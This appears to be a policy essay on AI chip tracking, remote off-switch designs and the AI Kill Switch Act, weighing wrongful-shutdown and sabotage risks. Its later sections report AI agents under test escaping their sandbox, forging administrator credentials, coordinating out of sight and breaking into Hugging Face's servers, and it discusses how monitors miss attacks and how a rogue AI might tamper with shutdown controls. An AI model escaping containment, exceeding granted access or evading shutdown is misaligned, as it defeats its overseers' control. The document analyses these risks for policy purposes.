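For data centres with no outside connection, the fund suggests inspections and certifications. The Foundation for American Innovation says that companies have used timing-based location checks for many years and that the results aren't trivial to fake. The fund also cites an estimate that smugglers moved 140,000 AI chips to China in 2024, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, and argues that better tracking would let the United States export more chips to friendly countries. If that's right, refusing to track chips also harms security.

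Rehman makes the opposite complaint, that the bill asks for "periodic" rather than random inspections, so a company might have time to move incriminating equipment before the inspectors arrived. The Commerce Department would decide which method to require. If it required only inspections at a data centre, the site would avoid the new software, but officials would learn less about its chips.

### Does the bill require a kill switch?

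None of the bill's versions requires a kill switch. The May 2025 text came closest, because it could have led to a requirement without another vote in Congress. Critics who read it as a mandate were describing something the bill made possible but did not order. The later versions make that reading much harder to defend.

The CAIS Action Fund overstates its case when it replies that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches and backdoors. The clause prevents anyone from reading the Act as an instruction to require a kill switch, but it doesn't forbid the Commerce Department to require one, and it doesn't mention backdoors. The June amendment also leaves the department's other enforcement powers under export law unchanged. If those powers already allow officials to demand a shutdown control as a condition of an export licence, the clause would not stop them.

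A small change in the clause's wording gives officials more discretion too. In July 2025 the clause also covered mechanisms that would "undermine the cybersecurity" of a chip, but by June 2026 it covered only those that would "meaningfully undermine" it. That may just be a sensible admission that any new software carries some risk. Supporters who say they want no kill switches could ask for a real ban, which would take one sentence: the department may not require any mechanism that can disable a chip remotely.

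### Do location checks create something to attack?

Location checks also give attackers a possible way in, because any program that accepts messages from a network could contain a mistake they can exploit. The added risk is probably small compared with that of a remote shutdown control. How serious a flaw is depends on where the program runs. A flaw in a monitoring tool on the server that houses the chip would be bad, but data centres already run many such tools. A flaw in the chip's own firmware would be more serious, because firmware has deeper control over the device.

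A well-designed location channel should also carry only random numbers and signatures. The attackers who disabled Viasat's modems needed a management command that could overwrite memory, and this channel would have no such command. A hacker who took over a landmark server could produce false location reports, but would have to find a separate flaw in the software to shut down a chip. A kill switch would already contain the shutdown command.

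The records may be a bigger security problem than the pings. Every version from the May 2025 bill to the June 2026 amendment, as far as their terms are public, lets the Commerce Department keep a list of exported chips with each chip's location and current user. The fund's assurance that the data stays with companies unless there is a problem doesn't fit well with that power. A hostile state that stole the list could use it to choose targets, but it couldn't shut down any chips with the list alone.

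The June amendment addresses some of these risks. It directs officials to examine whether later improvements to the checks could introduce new vulnerabilities, and to prioritize reducing cybersecurity and confidentiality risks. It also doesn't direct them to apply its requirements to chips in the United States, which answers part of O'Grady's worry, provided that manufacturers don't install the same software everywhere for convenience. A final rule may require companies to report failed checks, but it must first allow them reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism, so an honest owner with a bad connection wouldn't immediately be treated as a smuggler.

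A plain ping adds little to *q*, the chance of a wrongful shutdown in the earlier inequality. The added risk isn't zero, and nobody has published a good estimate of it. But critics who apply the full argument against kill switches to location checks overstate the danger, because a plain ping includes no shutdown command.

### Would they make a later shutdown law easier?

The critics have a stronger case here, because some researchers who proposed location checks have described shutdown as a possible next step. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a study from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), suggests that regulators could in future remotely lock down or throttle chips in restricted locations. Much of the later work on pings builds on this study. It says remote shutdown would depend on new controls inside the chip, so it describes separate engineering rather than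 a hidden use of the ping.

A shutdown scheme needs to identify each chip, exchange signed messages with it and keep track of who has it, and location checks would provide all of that. The Commerce Department would also gain staff and working relationships with the manufacturers. But location checks would not provide a mechanism in the chip that stops it from running, or a law requiring companies to build one.

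Rejecting location checks would not rule out a shutdown control, because a chip maker could still add one to some chips through a firmware update.

Location checks might lead to kill switches more through politics than through engineering. If the checks showed the Commerce Department that 50,000 smuggled chips were running in China, officials could investigate the seller and stop further shipments, but they couldn't get the chips back. Some members of Congress would then want a way to turn such chips off, and Foster is already planning a bill that would require a licence to operate. But tracking might also deter enough smuggling to make a kill switch seem unnecessary. So far, each major revision of the Chip Security Act has moved it further from shutdown, even as Congress has become more worried about smuggling.

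## Can a chip off-switch be protected from theft and misuse?

A chip off-switch can be only partly protected from theft and misuse. Splitting control among several key-holders makes it much harder to steal the power to shut down AI chips. But the leading designs rely on licences that expire, so an attacker can also stop chips by interrupting renewals, and most protections against such interruptions give a rogue AI more time to run. The licence requirement in Foster's planned bill would need a design of this kind, and nobody is known to have built a complete one for an AI chip.

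### How each design decides whether a chip may run

In January 2024 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and the RAND Corporation each proposed operating licences for AI chips. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposed a small security module on every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would block the chip unless it had current firmware and, where the rules required one, a current licence for that particular chip.

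RAND's version, called offline licensing, would ration how much a chip can do. As O'Gara and colleagues describe it, a meter counts something such as arithmetic operations, energy or data sent to memory. A signed licence allows a certain amount of it, and a throttle limits the chip once it has used that amount. An unlicensed chip would drop to 1% of its normal performance under RAND's scheme, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

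The researcher James Petrie then worked out a version that might run on chips already sold, using only a firmware update. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, the licence is a small signed file containing the chip's identity number, the licence's own number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks of the chip's internal clock. The example licence allows 10^15 cycles, which would last an H100 about a week. The chip follows four steps:

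1. When it starts, it looks in its memory for a licence that has a valid signature, matches its identity and has a higher number than any it has used before.
2. It records the licence's number, so that nobody can use the licence again, and adds the cycles to its allowance.
3. It counts the allowance down as it works.
4. At zero, it halts and looks for another licence.

A smuggler who defeats that one mechanism has a working chip. Petrie's second design, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, therefore spreads thousands of *security blocks* across the chip. Each block controls a minor but essential function, such as adding numbers or steering data left or right. The block generates a random number, sends it to the licence issuer and waits for a licence signed for that number. Without one, the function stops working and the chip's calculations go wrong. To use an unlicensed chip, the smuggler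 would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

Petrie estimates that each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need at most 400 million. That is about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an H100.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a design called FlexHEG, which seals the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that handles all enforcement. This guarantee processor can inspect all data entering or leaving the chip, and can enforce a licence, a limit on the size of a training run or a list of permitted locations. Updates can change these rules, and the power to issue them could belong to anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled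 Guarantees*, expect the design's most distinctive benefits to be in international governance.

### What exists so far

Many of the parts needed for a chip off-switch are already in commercial use. CNAS notes that iPhones block unauthorised apps, and that Google remotely checks whether anyone has compromised the chips in its data centres. Intel sells processors with features that stay locked until the customer buys a licence. According to Nvidia's documentation, the H100 rejects firmware without a valid signature and can block a return to older versions. On that basis, Petrie guessed in 2024 that a firmware off-switch would take three months to demonstrate and six to make more robust. But the public documents don't show whether the H100 has enough protected memory to record used licences.

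CNAS also warns that commercial versions of these features are not usually built to resist a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. Such an attacker could have a laboratory and a few thousand identical chips to practise on, while an iPhone's owner rarely has the equivalent.

The newer designs are further from use. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) mentions a FlexHEG prototype that measures power use in detail, which is a step towards monitoring a chip but doesn't test an off-switch under shared control. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls FlexHEGs "conceptual" and recommends working on offline licensing in parallel. The security blocks exist only as a circuit design.

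In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rated the readiness of 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-point scale. Off-switches got the second-lowest rating, for ideas that are technically plausible but have no working prototype. Cryptographic control shared among several parties got the lowest rating, "speculative".

The same paper compares three ways to build the meter that a licence depends on. Security blocks provide redundancy, but they are spread across the chip with no protective boundary, which leaves them physically exposed. A guarantee processor is easier to protect physically, but it is a single point of failure, and nobody has published how much passing all the chip's data through a second processor would slow it down. Reusing the performance counters already on AI chips is the cheapest option but also the weakest, because engineers designed those counters for debugging.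 The paper suggests using the counters for cooperative domestic companies and enclosed processors for international agreements.

This comparison is mainly about preventing owners from cheating. Redundancy looks less attractive if the concern is wrongful shutdown, because an honest owner needs practically all of the blocks to work, while a cheat has to defeat most of them. If a chip had 10,000 blocks, and each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of wrongly refusing to operate, about 1% of chips would fail every year. A data centre could cope with scattered failures like these, but not with a design flaw that made the same block fail in every chip.

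*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also says that 40,000 transistors would probably be too few once designers had added defences against physical attacks, including attempts to work out secrets from a circuit's power use. That last concern applies less to the main type of block, which stores only a public key and so has no secrets to leak. Even if every block had to be five times as large, 10,000 of them would add only 2.5% to an H100's transistor count, so size probably won't decide whether this design is practical.

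### Stop commands and expiring licences

All these designs use an expiring licence instead of a stop command. Petrie and colleagues explain that such a licence is the only reliable remote off-switch, because the owner controls what information reaches the chip and can block a command to stop. Their reasoning is sound, but using a licence also reverses the effect of the attacks described earlier.

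| What the attacker does | If chips obey a stop command | If chips need a licence |
|---|---|---|
| Steals the signing key | Can stop the chips | Can keep forbidden chips running |
| Blocks messages to the chips | Can keep forbidden chips running | Can stop the chips once their licences expire |
| Destroys every copy of the key | Nobody can order the chips to stop | The chips stop for good once their licences expire |

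Licences make all lawful users depend on the agency that issues them. Even without an attack, a fire in the agency's building or a dispute over its budget could eventually stop users' chips.

The case for licences is strongest when the chip's owner is the adversary, as with a smuggled chip. A cloud company that intends to obey the law has no reason to block a stop command, so a legislature could reasonably require licences for exported chips and only a stop command for domestic ones. The main weakness of this compromise is that a rogue AI might gain control of the company's network and block the command. Requiring both controls on the same chip would fix that, but would also give a saboteur two ways to stop the chip.

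### How long should a licence last?

A longer licence protects lawful users during an outage but gives a rogue AI the same extra time, and the papers suggest quite different lengths. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes licences that last days. Petrie and colleagues give three months as an example of how often a FlexHEG chip might have to install an update or stop working, so the update acts as a kind of licence. In the firmware design, the chip's memory may determine the length. The safest place to record used licences is memory that can be written only once, and a chip might have only tens or hundreds of spare bits of it. At one bit per licence, a chip with 100 spare bits and a working life of five years would need licences that last about 18 days.

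Renewing licences early makes chips much less likely to stop during an outage at the issuer. Suppose that licences last ten days from issue and that the chips in a data centre renew at different times. If each chip waits until the last moment, a three-day outage will stop about 30% of them. If each renews when it has five days left, the same outage will stop none. But early renewal also slows a deliberate shutdown, because the average chip will have 7.5 days left to run instead of 5 when the authorities want to stop the chips.

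However, early renewal doesn't protect a chip that restarts. In the security-block design, the allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power, and an old licence won't match the block's new random number. A power cut during an outage at the issuer would therefore stop the chips immediately, however long their licences had left. A chip with the firmware design also loses a partly used licence when it powers off, but it can store several unused ones in memory and use those when it restarts.

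Spare licences are just as useful to an owner who plans to break the rules and wants to keep the chips running afterwards. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* suggests that a regulator could limit this by demanding proof that a chip has used its old licences before issuing more. A regulator could also vary the number of spares, allowing months' worth for a hospital and very few for a cluster large enough to train a frontier model.

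A grace period that lets a chip run at full speed for three days after its licence expires in effect extends the licence by three days. A grace period does more good if it limits what the chip can do. RAND's fallback to 1% speed is one version, but it would hinder small users while leaving large clusters with considerable computing power. A scan analysis that normally takes a minute would take 100 minutes, while a cluster of 100,000 chips could still do the work of 1,000.

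Petrie and colleagues propose a better option, a "baseline ruleset", which they compare to a "bill of rights". Even without a valid licence, a chip could still run in a small cluster or run specific programs that the authorities had signed as safe. A hospital's handful of chips would keep working while a frontier training run stopped. If the authorities signed the most popular models, most chips that only run finished models might never need a licence. This measure would probably reduce *M*, the cost of a wrongful shutdown in the earlier inequality, more than any other in these papers.

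The baseline protects people only if it is hard to revoke, but that also makes it hard to fix. A loophole might last as long as the chip, and a model that the authorities had signed as safe might turn out to be dangerous.

**Renewal without a network.** A licence is only data, so it can reach a chip by any route. For data centres with no outside connection, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests data diodes, links that physically carry information in only one direction, so that licences could go in but nothing could come out. Diodes wouldn't work with security blocks, which must first send out their random numbers in requests of roughly 10 kilobytes per chip. But the requests from 100,000 chips would total about a gigabyte, which someone could carry to the issuer on a memory stick.

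A data centre that has practised this could keep running for as long as an attack on its connection lasted. The method would not help against an attack on the issuer's signing system, because there would be no new licences to carry back.

### Splitting control among several key-holders

Consider a stop command under quorum control with five key-holders, where an attacker has a 5% chance of compromising each one and the five are independent. If any three can approve a command, the attacker needs at least three of them, and the chance of that is

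10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%

The three terms are the chances of compromising exactly three, exactly four and all five key-holders. The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to pick three and four holders out of five. With a single key-holder, the chance would be 5%, so the quorum makes a forged order about 43 times less likely.

A valid order can also fail because too many key-holders are unreachable. If each is independently unreachable 10% of the time, the chance that at least three are unreachable at once, which would block the order, is about 0.9% (using the same formula with 0.1 in place of 0.05). The table shows how both risks change with the number of signatures required.

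| Signatures needed | Chance that an attacker can forge a message | Chance that a valid message fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 10% |
| 1 of 5 | 23% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 8% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

Requiring three of five holders to approve an order makes it much harder to forge, and much less likely to fail in an emergency, than relying on a single holder. Requiring all five would make forgery almost impossible, but about two in five emergency orders would fail.

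Licences reverse the two risks, so a forged licence keeps a forbidden chip running and a failed renewal stops a lawful one. Compromised key-holders can cause a shutdown just by refusing to sign. If each holder has a 10% chance of being unreachable and a further 5% chance of being controlled by an attacker who makes it refuse, a renewal that needs three of five signatures fails about 2.7% of the time. Owners can try again until the old licence runs out, which is another reason to renew early.

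Petrie and colleagues mention several possible rules for licensing a chip, including requiring signatures from all of a group of governments, from a majority, or from any one of them. If any one of five governments can license a chip, all five must refuse before it stops. This gives strong protection against wrongful shutdown and might reassure countries that distrust whoever holds the keys. But a single government, or a thief with its key, could keep a dangerous cluster running even if the other four refused to sign.

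### When the key-holders are not independent

The calculations above assume that the key-holders fail independently of one another. In practice, all five might store their keys in the same brand of device, rent servers from the same cloud company or hire the same contractor.

If there is a 1% chance that a flaw in shared software exposes all five keys at once, the chance of a forged order under the three-of-five rule rises nearly tenfold, from 0.12% to about 1.1%. Requiring four or five signatures would barely help, because the flaw exposes every key. Limiting each supplier to fewer key-holders than the quorum requires is a sensible safeguard against both such flaws and outages. If a supplier serves only two of the five, a flaw in its product exposes two keys, and an attacker still has to get a third elsewhere.

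The key-holders may also rely on the same evidence, and computers rather than people might sign the licences. One calculation in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licences per block per day, which comes to about 23,000 signatures a second. Officials could not review that many, so each key-holder would need a computer that signs automatically for every chip on an approved list. If all five computers relied on the same list, an attacker who altered it could stop chips without obtaining a key. Stop commands should be rare enough for people to check each one.

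In the firmware design, the public key by which the chip recognises the regulator is stored in the firmware, so someone with the manufacturer's signing key could replace it and bypass a quorum of regulators. If an attacker has a 5% chance of getting the signing key, the 0.12% chance of getting a quorum of keys is irrelevant. Any quorum therefore has to cover firmware updates as well as licences. FlexHEG could do this by requiring several states to sign each update. The security blocks avoid the problem by building the regulator's public key permanently into the circuit.

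Nobody has shown that shared control would work at this scale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no prototype, and lists as an open question what to do when a key-holder doesn't respond. O'Gara and colleagues also leave licences issued by several parties to further research.

### Sabotage gets less attention than cheating

The design papers examine cheating by owners much more closely than sabotage against them. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* lists eight kinds of attack, such as altering firmware, reusing licences and tampering with meters, and treats them all as ways to evade the control. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* does aim to prevent attackers from using the blocks against lawful users, but only three of its ten kinds of attack could clearly cause a wrongful shutdown: destroying the keys, disrupting the network, and inserting a backdoor during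 design or manufacture.

Protection against sabotage also has to meet a stricter standard than protection against cheating. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which proposes chips that disable themselves when a licence expires, says that such measures are not meant to be perfectly secure and should reduce the number of working smuggled chips. That is a reasonable aim for smuggling, where stopping nine smugglers in ten is well worth doing, but a single saboteur who gets past the control may be able to stop every chip.

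### Flaws that nobody can patch

Manufacturers can't correct a chip's circuits after they sell it, and security hardware has a poor record. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites Intel's SGX, a protected area inside its processors that researchers have repeatedly breached.

Petrie suggests mixing several types of security block, some of which use different cryptography and some none at all, so that defeating one type doesn't unlock the whole chip. This again helps more against cheats than against saboteurs, because an honest owner would presumably need valid licences for every type, and a fault in any of them could stop the chip.

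FlexHEG has a similar problem. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests using three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and following the majority's decision, but notes that this may make it easier for one compromised processor to sabotage the chip. If majority voting works properly, the other two processors should outvote the compromised one. But a chip that stopped whenever its processors disagreed would be easier to sabotage than a chip with only one processor.

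Owners can also bypass an off-switch without stealing a key if the manufacturer signs and releases firmware with a security flaw. Those who stay on that version can keep exploiting the flaw indefinitely. In 2021 Nvidia limited how fast some of its graphics cards could mine cryptocurrency, then accidentally released a driver that removed the limit on one model.

The enclosure adds a risk of physical damage. If it detects tampering, it can erase the chip's secrets and, optionally, blow microscopic fuses that permanently disable the chip. Petrie and colleagues keep this system separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely, an important protection against mass sabotage. False alarms would still be possible, and O'Gara and colleagues warn that even a low rate of them could disrupt a cluster of thousands of chips.

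### Replacing chips and recovering from a shutdown

CNAS estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop adequate hardware security. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds about four more years before enough chips would have it. A project that began now would therefore finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* gives a more optimistic estimate of two to four years for a first deployment, if engineers can easily add the parts to existing equipment.

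Old chips may matter less than those dates suggest. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips was doubling every ten months. At that pace, chips sold in the previous 20 months would provide at least three-quarters of the total, so an off-switch in every new chip would soon cover most of it. But a flaw in the switch discovered 20 months after launch would also be in most of the world's computing power, and removing the flaw could mean replacing all those chips.

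How quickly lawful users recovered from a wrongful shutdown would depend on what the attacker had done. If the attacker had only blocked renewals, the chips would be undamaged and would start again once they received new licences. A million chips with 1,000 security blocks each would need a billion signatures, which would take 12 hours for an issuer built for the normal 23,000 a second. Under a three-of-five rule, at least three key-holders would each have to sign a billion times. The issuer would need spare capacity and a list, made in advance, of which hospitals and emergency services should receive licences first.

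Recovery from a key theft would also depend on whether the chips could accept a new key. If the attacker had destroyed every copy of the key, chips with a baseline ruleset would keep their basic functions, but chips with only hardwired security blocks would be permanently unusable.

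## What would a shutdown law add to the controls AI companies already have?

A company that runs its own model can already turn it off, so a shutdown law would add very few technical controls. It would require the company to keep the off-switch working and let an official order the company to use it. Most of the extra security risk would come from the way those orders reach the company and from adding remote off-switches to systems that don't have them today.

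### The controls that already exist

Each request to a hosted model passes through software that the developer controls, so the developer can stop answering requests, cancel a customer's access keys, suspend an account or withdraw the model completely.

Companies have recently added faster and more selective controls, such as Salesforce's Agent Kill Switch. Scribner reports Salesforce's claim that a stop order holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but cites no outside test of that claim.

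OpenAI changed its procedures after its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes software that reads a model's chain of thought (the working notes the model writes before acting) and pages researchers and security engineers if it finds something dangerous. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Its end goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

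Pausing when in doubt is sensible for a research run, because a wrongful pause mostly wastes computing time. It would be riskier for a service that hospitals or banks use. Anyone who could produce convincing false alarms faster than staff could check them could cause a shutdown without access to the shutdown control. Full automation would also remove the person who might notice that the alarms were false.

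Automation would cause some wrongful shutdowns even without an attacker, because dangerous behaviour is rare. Suppose a monitor reads a million agent sessions a day, of which two are dangerous. If it catches half of the dangerous sessions and wrongly flags one harmless session in 10,000, it will raise about 101 alarms a day, of which about 100 will be false. Stopping one session per alarm would only make about a hundred users start again, but stopping the whole service each time would mean it hardly ever ran. Automatic controls are much safer if each alarm can stop only a small part of the service.

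Catching half is a realistic assumption. Scribner reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring missed half of the attacks in all ten tests and caught only eight every time. A more sensitive monitor would catch more attacks but would usually raise more false alarms too.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on 23 July 2026. Lieu's office posted a draft of the bill dated 13 July. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) gives the same thresholds, deadlines and fines for the introduced version.

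The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, at US cloud prices. It applies to companies that run such a system, or a product that incorporates one, and offer it to others through a hosted service or something similar. A company must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Systems offered only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. The Department of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, would update these definitions within 90 days of the law's passage and then every year, so the thresholds might soon change.

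By the same 90-day deadline, the department would have to require each covered company to be able to do four things:

- stop the model's inference, which means stopping it from producing answers or taking actions;
- end users' access to it;
- suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use that the company or the department has identified as a risk;
- shut the technology down.

Lieu's office says companies would also have to be able to throttle their systems, but the draft only requires the department to consider mandating this. The department must also consider other milder measures, such as disabling a single capability and moving dependent work to a backup system or an earlier version of the model.

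**When the government could give an order.** The department must first determine that a "covered incident" has occurred, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. There are four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
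- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Only the second kind requires a minimum level of harm. This affects the risk of wrongful shutdown, because an attacker would find it very hard to fake a disaster with ten deaths. Faking evidence that a model had hidden an intention would be easier, and the company might struggle to disprove it.

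An order must be proportionate to the incident. The company carries it out, preserves the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and its operating records, warns users where practicable, and confirms to the department that it has complied. Officials check compliance afterwards by audit, telemetry or inspection, but only the company's staff operate the control.

A company has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider an order, but asking does not suspend it. The department then has five days to answer, and if it doesn't, the request fails. A company that used its full 48 hours could therefore be offline for a week before the department decided. The company can also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. Courts can usually suspend an agency's order while they consider a challenge, and the draft doesn't take that power away. The draft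 sets no expiry date for an order and no procedure for lifting one when the danger has passed.

Breaking the law could cost a company up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day if it violated the emergency provisions. A company that only just met the revenue threshold would earn about $1.4 million a day from its model, so defying an order could cost it nearly 15 times what it made by staying online. Fines that large are a good answer to Vermeer's worry that companies have no incentive to use a kill switch, but they also put pressure on companies to obey an order before checking that it is real. The pressure may be weaker in practice, because the department has to hold a hearing before it fines a company and must consider whether the company acted in good faith. An hour spent checking an order would probably not lead to a large fine.

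### What the draft leaves out

When the department writes its shutdown rule, it must consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. The draft doesn't repeat that requirement for emergency orders, which only have to be proportionate to the "nature and immediacy" of the incident. An official could therefore order a shutdown without first finding out which hospitals or power companies relied on the model.

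The draft also doesn't require companies to protect the shutdown control from hackers or insiders, and it gives them no way to verify that an order is genuine. CISA could fill both gaps. It might interpret the duty to "maintain" a shutdown capability as requiring companies to keep it secure, or it could give advice in the voluntary standards that the bill requires it to publish. But companies could ignore them, and CISA would have 180 days to publish them, twice as long as for the binding rule, so some companies might have built or changed their controls by then.

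The reporting rules also have a gap. Companies would have 15 days to report a covered incident, but hijacking the control to turn off a healthy service would not clearly count as one, because the AI would have done nothing wrong and nobody would have interfered with a *lawful* shutdown. The department in charge of kill switches might therefore not learn of the first successful hijacking through this law.

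### Would the law have helped in July?

The sponsors' main example is the break-in at Hugging Face. Lieu and Moran used it to argue for the bill when they announced it, but it wasn't the bill's origin. The draft is dated three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced*.

OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, with reduced safeguards, on a set of very difficult exercises. The AI agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. They reached the internet through an internal service for downloading software packages, posted their findings there for each other, and looked for answers elsewhere. On 11 July they began running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the company began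 stopping the test runs that day.

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) blames GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. OpenAI later investigated and found that an unreleased research model was mainly responsible, although agents using Sol took part.

OpenAI could have stopped the runs on any of the eight days in between. It had a working off-switch but didn't know it needed to use it. One of its teams had noticed an agent reaching the internet without permission in late May, but the leaders who dealt with the first security alarm in July didn't know about the message board. A legal duty to maintain a shutdown capability would have changed none of this. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face's systems, which suggests better detection would have helped far more.

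The incident does support the sponsors in another way. On 13 July the agents obtained the internal service's signing key and used it to forge administrator credentials, and by 19 July they had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI doesn't report that they tried to prevent a shutdown, but if the shutdown controls had been on that cluster, the agents might have been able to tamper with them. A law could require companies to keep the off-switch out of the model's reach, but the draft doesn't.

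It is also unclear whether the July break-in would have counted as a covered incident, because the bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". An opinion article in CyberScoop, *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes*, objects that this leaves out the events that alarmed lawmakers. The exemption may be narrower than the article suggests, because the draft defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and a break-in at another company hardly fits that definition. However, the draft does not define "other structured testing", so a company could still argue that the exemption applies.

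By late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, the last weeks before newly elected members take their seats in January. If Congress doesn't, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. House Democrats elected Lieu chair of their caucus, their fourth-highest post, on 18 November, so he would be in a better position to promote a reintroduced bill.

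### Is it a backdoor?

The CyberScoop article calls the bill a demand for a backdoor. AI agents are moving into banking, power grids and water systems, and the article argues that a mandatory off-switch would create a point of failure shared by all these systems. It concedes that the bill threatens availability, whereas the Clipper Chip threatened confidentiality. It also repeats the common but mistaken claim that Clipper's flaw gave outsiders a way in.

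A bigger problem with the article is that it treats the switch as something companies would have to build, when developers of hosted models already have one. A bank that relies on a single hosted model could already lose access to it because of hackers, an outage or the developer's own decision. The law would add only the risk of a bad or forged government order and any risk from new equipment a company installed to comply.

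Some of the article's other complaints are stronger, including that CISA would get too much discretion. Under the draft, officials would rewrite definitions every year, and three kinds of incident would have no minimum harm threshold. The article also fairly criticizes revenue and computing power as measures of danger, since a small company's agent could do a great deal of damage. But revenue is quite useful for assessing the security objection, because it identifies the services whose wrongful shutdown would probably affect the most people.

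*An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (Washington Examiner, 2026) opens with a rogue AI that has disabled air traffic control and changed the passwords on its own servers to lock out people trying to stop it. The writers, self-described lawyers and technologists, regard this as science fiction and a poor basis for policy. The part about administrator access looks less fanciful since OpenAI's report, published four weeks later. The scenario also raises a problem for the bill, because a shutdown command may not work if it runs on servers the AI has taken over, and somebody would then have to go and cut the power.

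Both articles recommend other remedies instead. The Washington Examiner article calls for rigorous testing, security by design and resilience, while the CyberScoop article calls for compulsory red-teaming, stronger security requirements and clear rules on liability. The CyberScoop article adds that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation hasn't finished its security standards for AI agents. All of these remedies are compatible with an off-switch. Resilience would reduce the harm from both wrongful shutdowns and ordinary outages, so it is worth having whether or not the bill passes.

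### What supporters say

Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI says in the sponsors' announcement that no law guarantees that AI companies can shut their systems down. This is the best argument for requiring companies to keep a control they already have. Without a law, a company could let the control deteriorate or redesign its service in a way that made it useless, and outsiders might not find out until an emergency.

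The government's existing powers are also clumsy. In *AI is already too powerful*, Lieu (2026) describes how a Commerce Department export control order in June resulted in Anthropic's two most powerful models going offline. He says officials had no graduated options and had to improvise with a tool that wasn't designed for AI emergencies. The Act would give them a procedure, under which Lieu writes that the government would "restrict first, shut down only when nothing less will do". That is slightly gentler than the draft, which requires a proportionate response and so could let an official decide that a full shutdown was proportionate from the start.

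Lieu also compares AI to factories, subways, power grids and jet skis, which all have kill switches. A jet ski's switch is usually a cord attached to the rider, so a hacker can't trigger it remotely. The comparison therefore supports a switch held by the operator, which is mostly what the Act requires, but it is a much weaker argument for a remote control held by the government. Power grids are an awkward example for Lieu because hackers have remotely cut power on Ukraine's grid.

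Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, another supporter, argues that developers who can monitor and stop their agents will release products faster and win more customers. If he is right, developers already have a good commercial reason to build these controls, and the law is less necessary. The sponsors also cite a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported a shutdown requirement. Neither the announcement nor Lieu's article discusses what would happen if hackers took over the shutdown control.

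### Where the duty would add something to attack

If a company hosts its own model, a shutdown law would expand the attack surface mainly by adding a channel for government orders. The expansion would be small if CISA sent each order to named people at the company, who called back to confirm it.

The risk would be much larger if companies connected their shutdown controls to a government system that sent commands automatically. The draft doesn't require this, but two of its provisions could lead to it. Companies must be able to suspend accounts that the department identifies, and the easiest way to apply a long list is with software. An attacker who altered the list could then cut off a hospital or a newspaper without stopping the whole model, and fewer people might notice. The department may also use telemetry to check that a company has obeyed. That data feed could leak information, but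 it would work as a remote kill switch only if it also carried commands back to the company.

Some customers run a model on their own machines, where the developer may have no way to turn it off. California's SB 1047 limited the shutdown duty to copies that the developer controlled. The AI Kill Switch Act has no such limit and requires covered companies to be able to "shut down such technology". If officials took this to include copies in a bank's own data centre, the developer would have to build in a way to shut down each one remotely. The bank would then depend on the security of the developer's network as well as its own.

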